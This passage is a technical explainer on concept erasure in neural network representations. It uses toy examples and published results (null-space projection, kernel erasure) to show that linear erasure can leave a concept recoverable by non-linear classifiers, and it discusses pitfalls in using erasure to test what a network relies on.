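Neither method guarantees that the concept is gone. Suppose a layer's first unit outputs 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, while its second unit outputs 2 or −2 equally often for positives and 0 for negatives. LEACE would make the first unit constant but leave the second unchanged, because the second unit's average is already 0 in both classes. Squaring the second unit's output would still identify every positive.

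*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in real data. It used iterative null-space projection to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier could at first tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy, and after the projections it scored 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. These were fixed word vectors and not the activations of a deep network, but the result shows how much information can remain after a linear probe falls to chance. It doesn't show that the original encoding was non-linear, since a hyperplane had separated the words perfectly, but that the vectors held both linear and non-linear information about gender.

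In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could stop a chosen type of kernel classifier from predicting a concept, but the protection didn't carry over to other non-linear classifiers. They concluded that fully erasing a non-linearly encoded concept remained an open problem.

Protecting a concept from classifiers with one kind of curved boundary may not protect it from classifiers with another. Suppose, in one dimension, that the positives are at −2, 1 and 1, and the negatives are at 2, −1 and −1. Both classes have a mean of 0, and their squares both average 2, so a quadratic classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But a cubic classifier can separate them perfectly using the score 2h − h³, which is 4 or 1 for the positives and −4 or −1 for the negatives.

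These leftovers matter when researchers use erasure to test whether a network relies on a concept. The layers after the erasure are non-linear, so they may recover what a linear probe can't. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the concept, or may use it in a form the erasure missed. If the output gets worse, the erasure may have damaged something else, so a useful control is to remove the same number of random directions and compare how much the output worsens.

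The food-and-country classifier has both problems. Using a linear method to erase "country" would change nothing, because the two classes already have the same mean, and the later layers would still detect countries. Using one to erase "food" would delete the axis the two concepts share, so the network would lose "country" as well. A researcher who ran both tests could wrongly conclude that the layer holds no information about countries and that the network needs information about food to recognise them.
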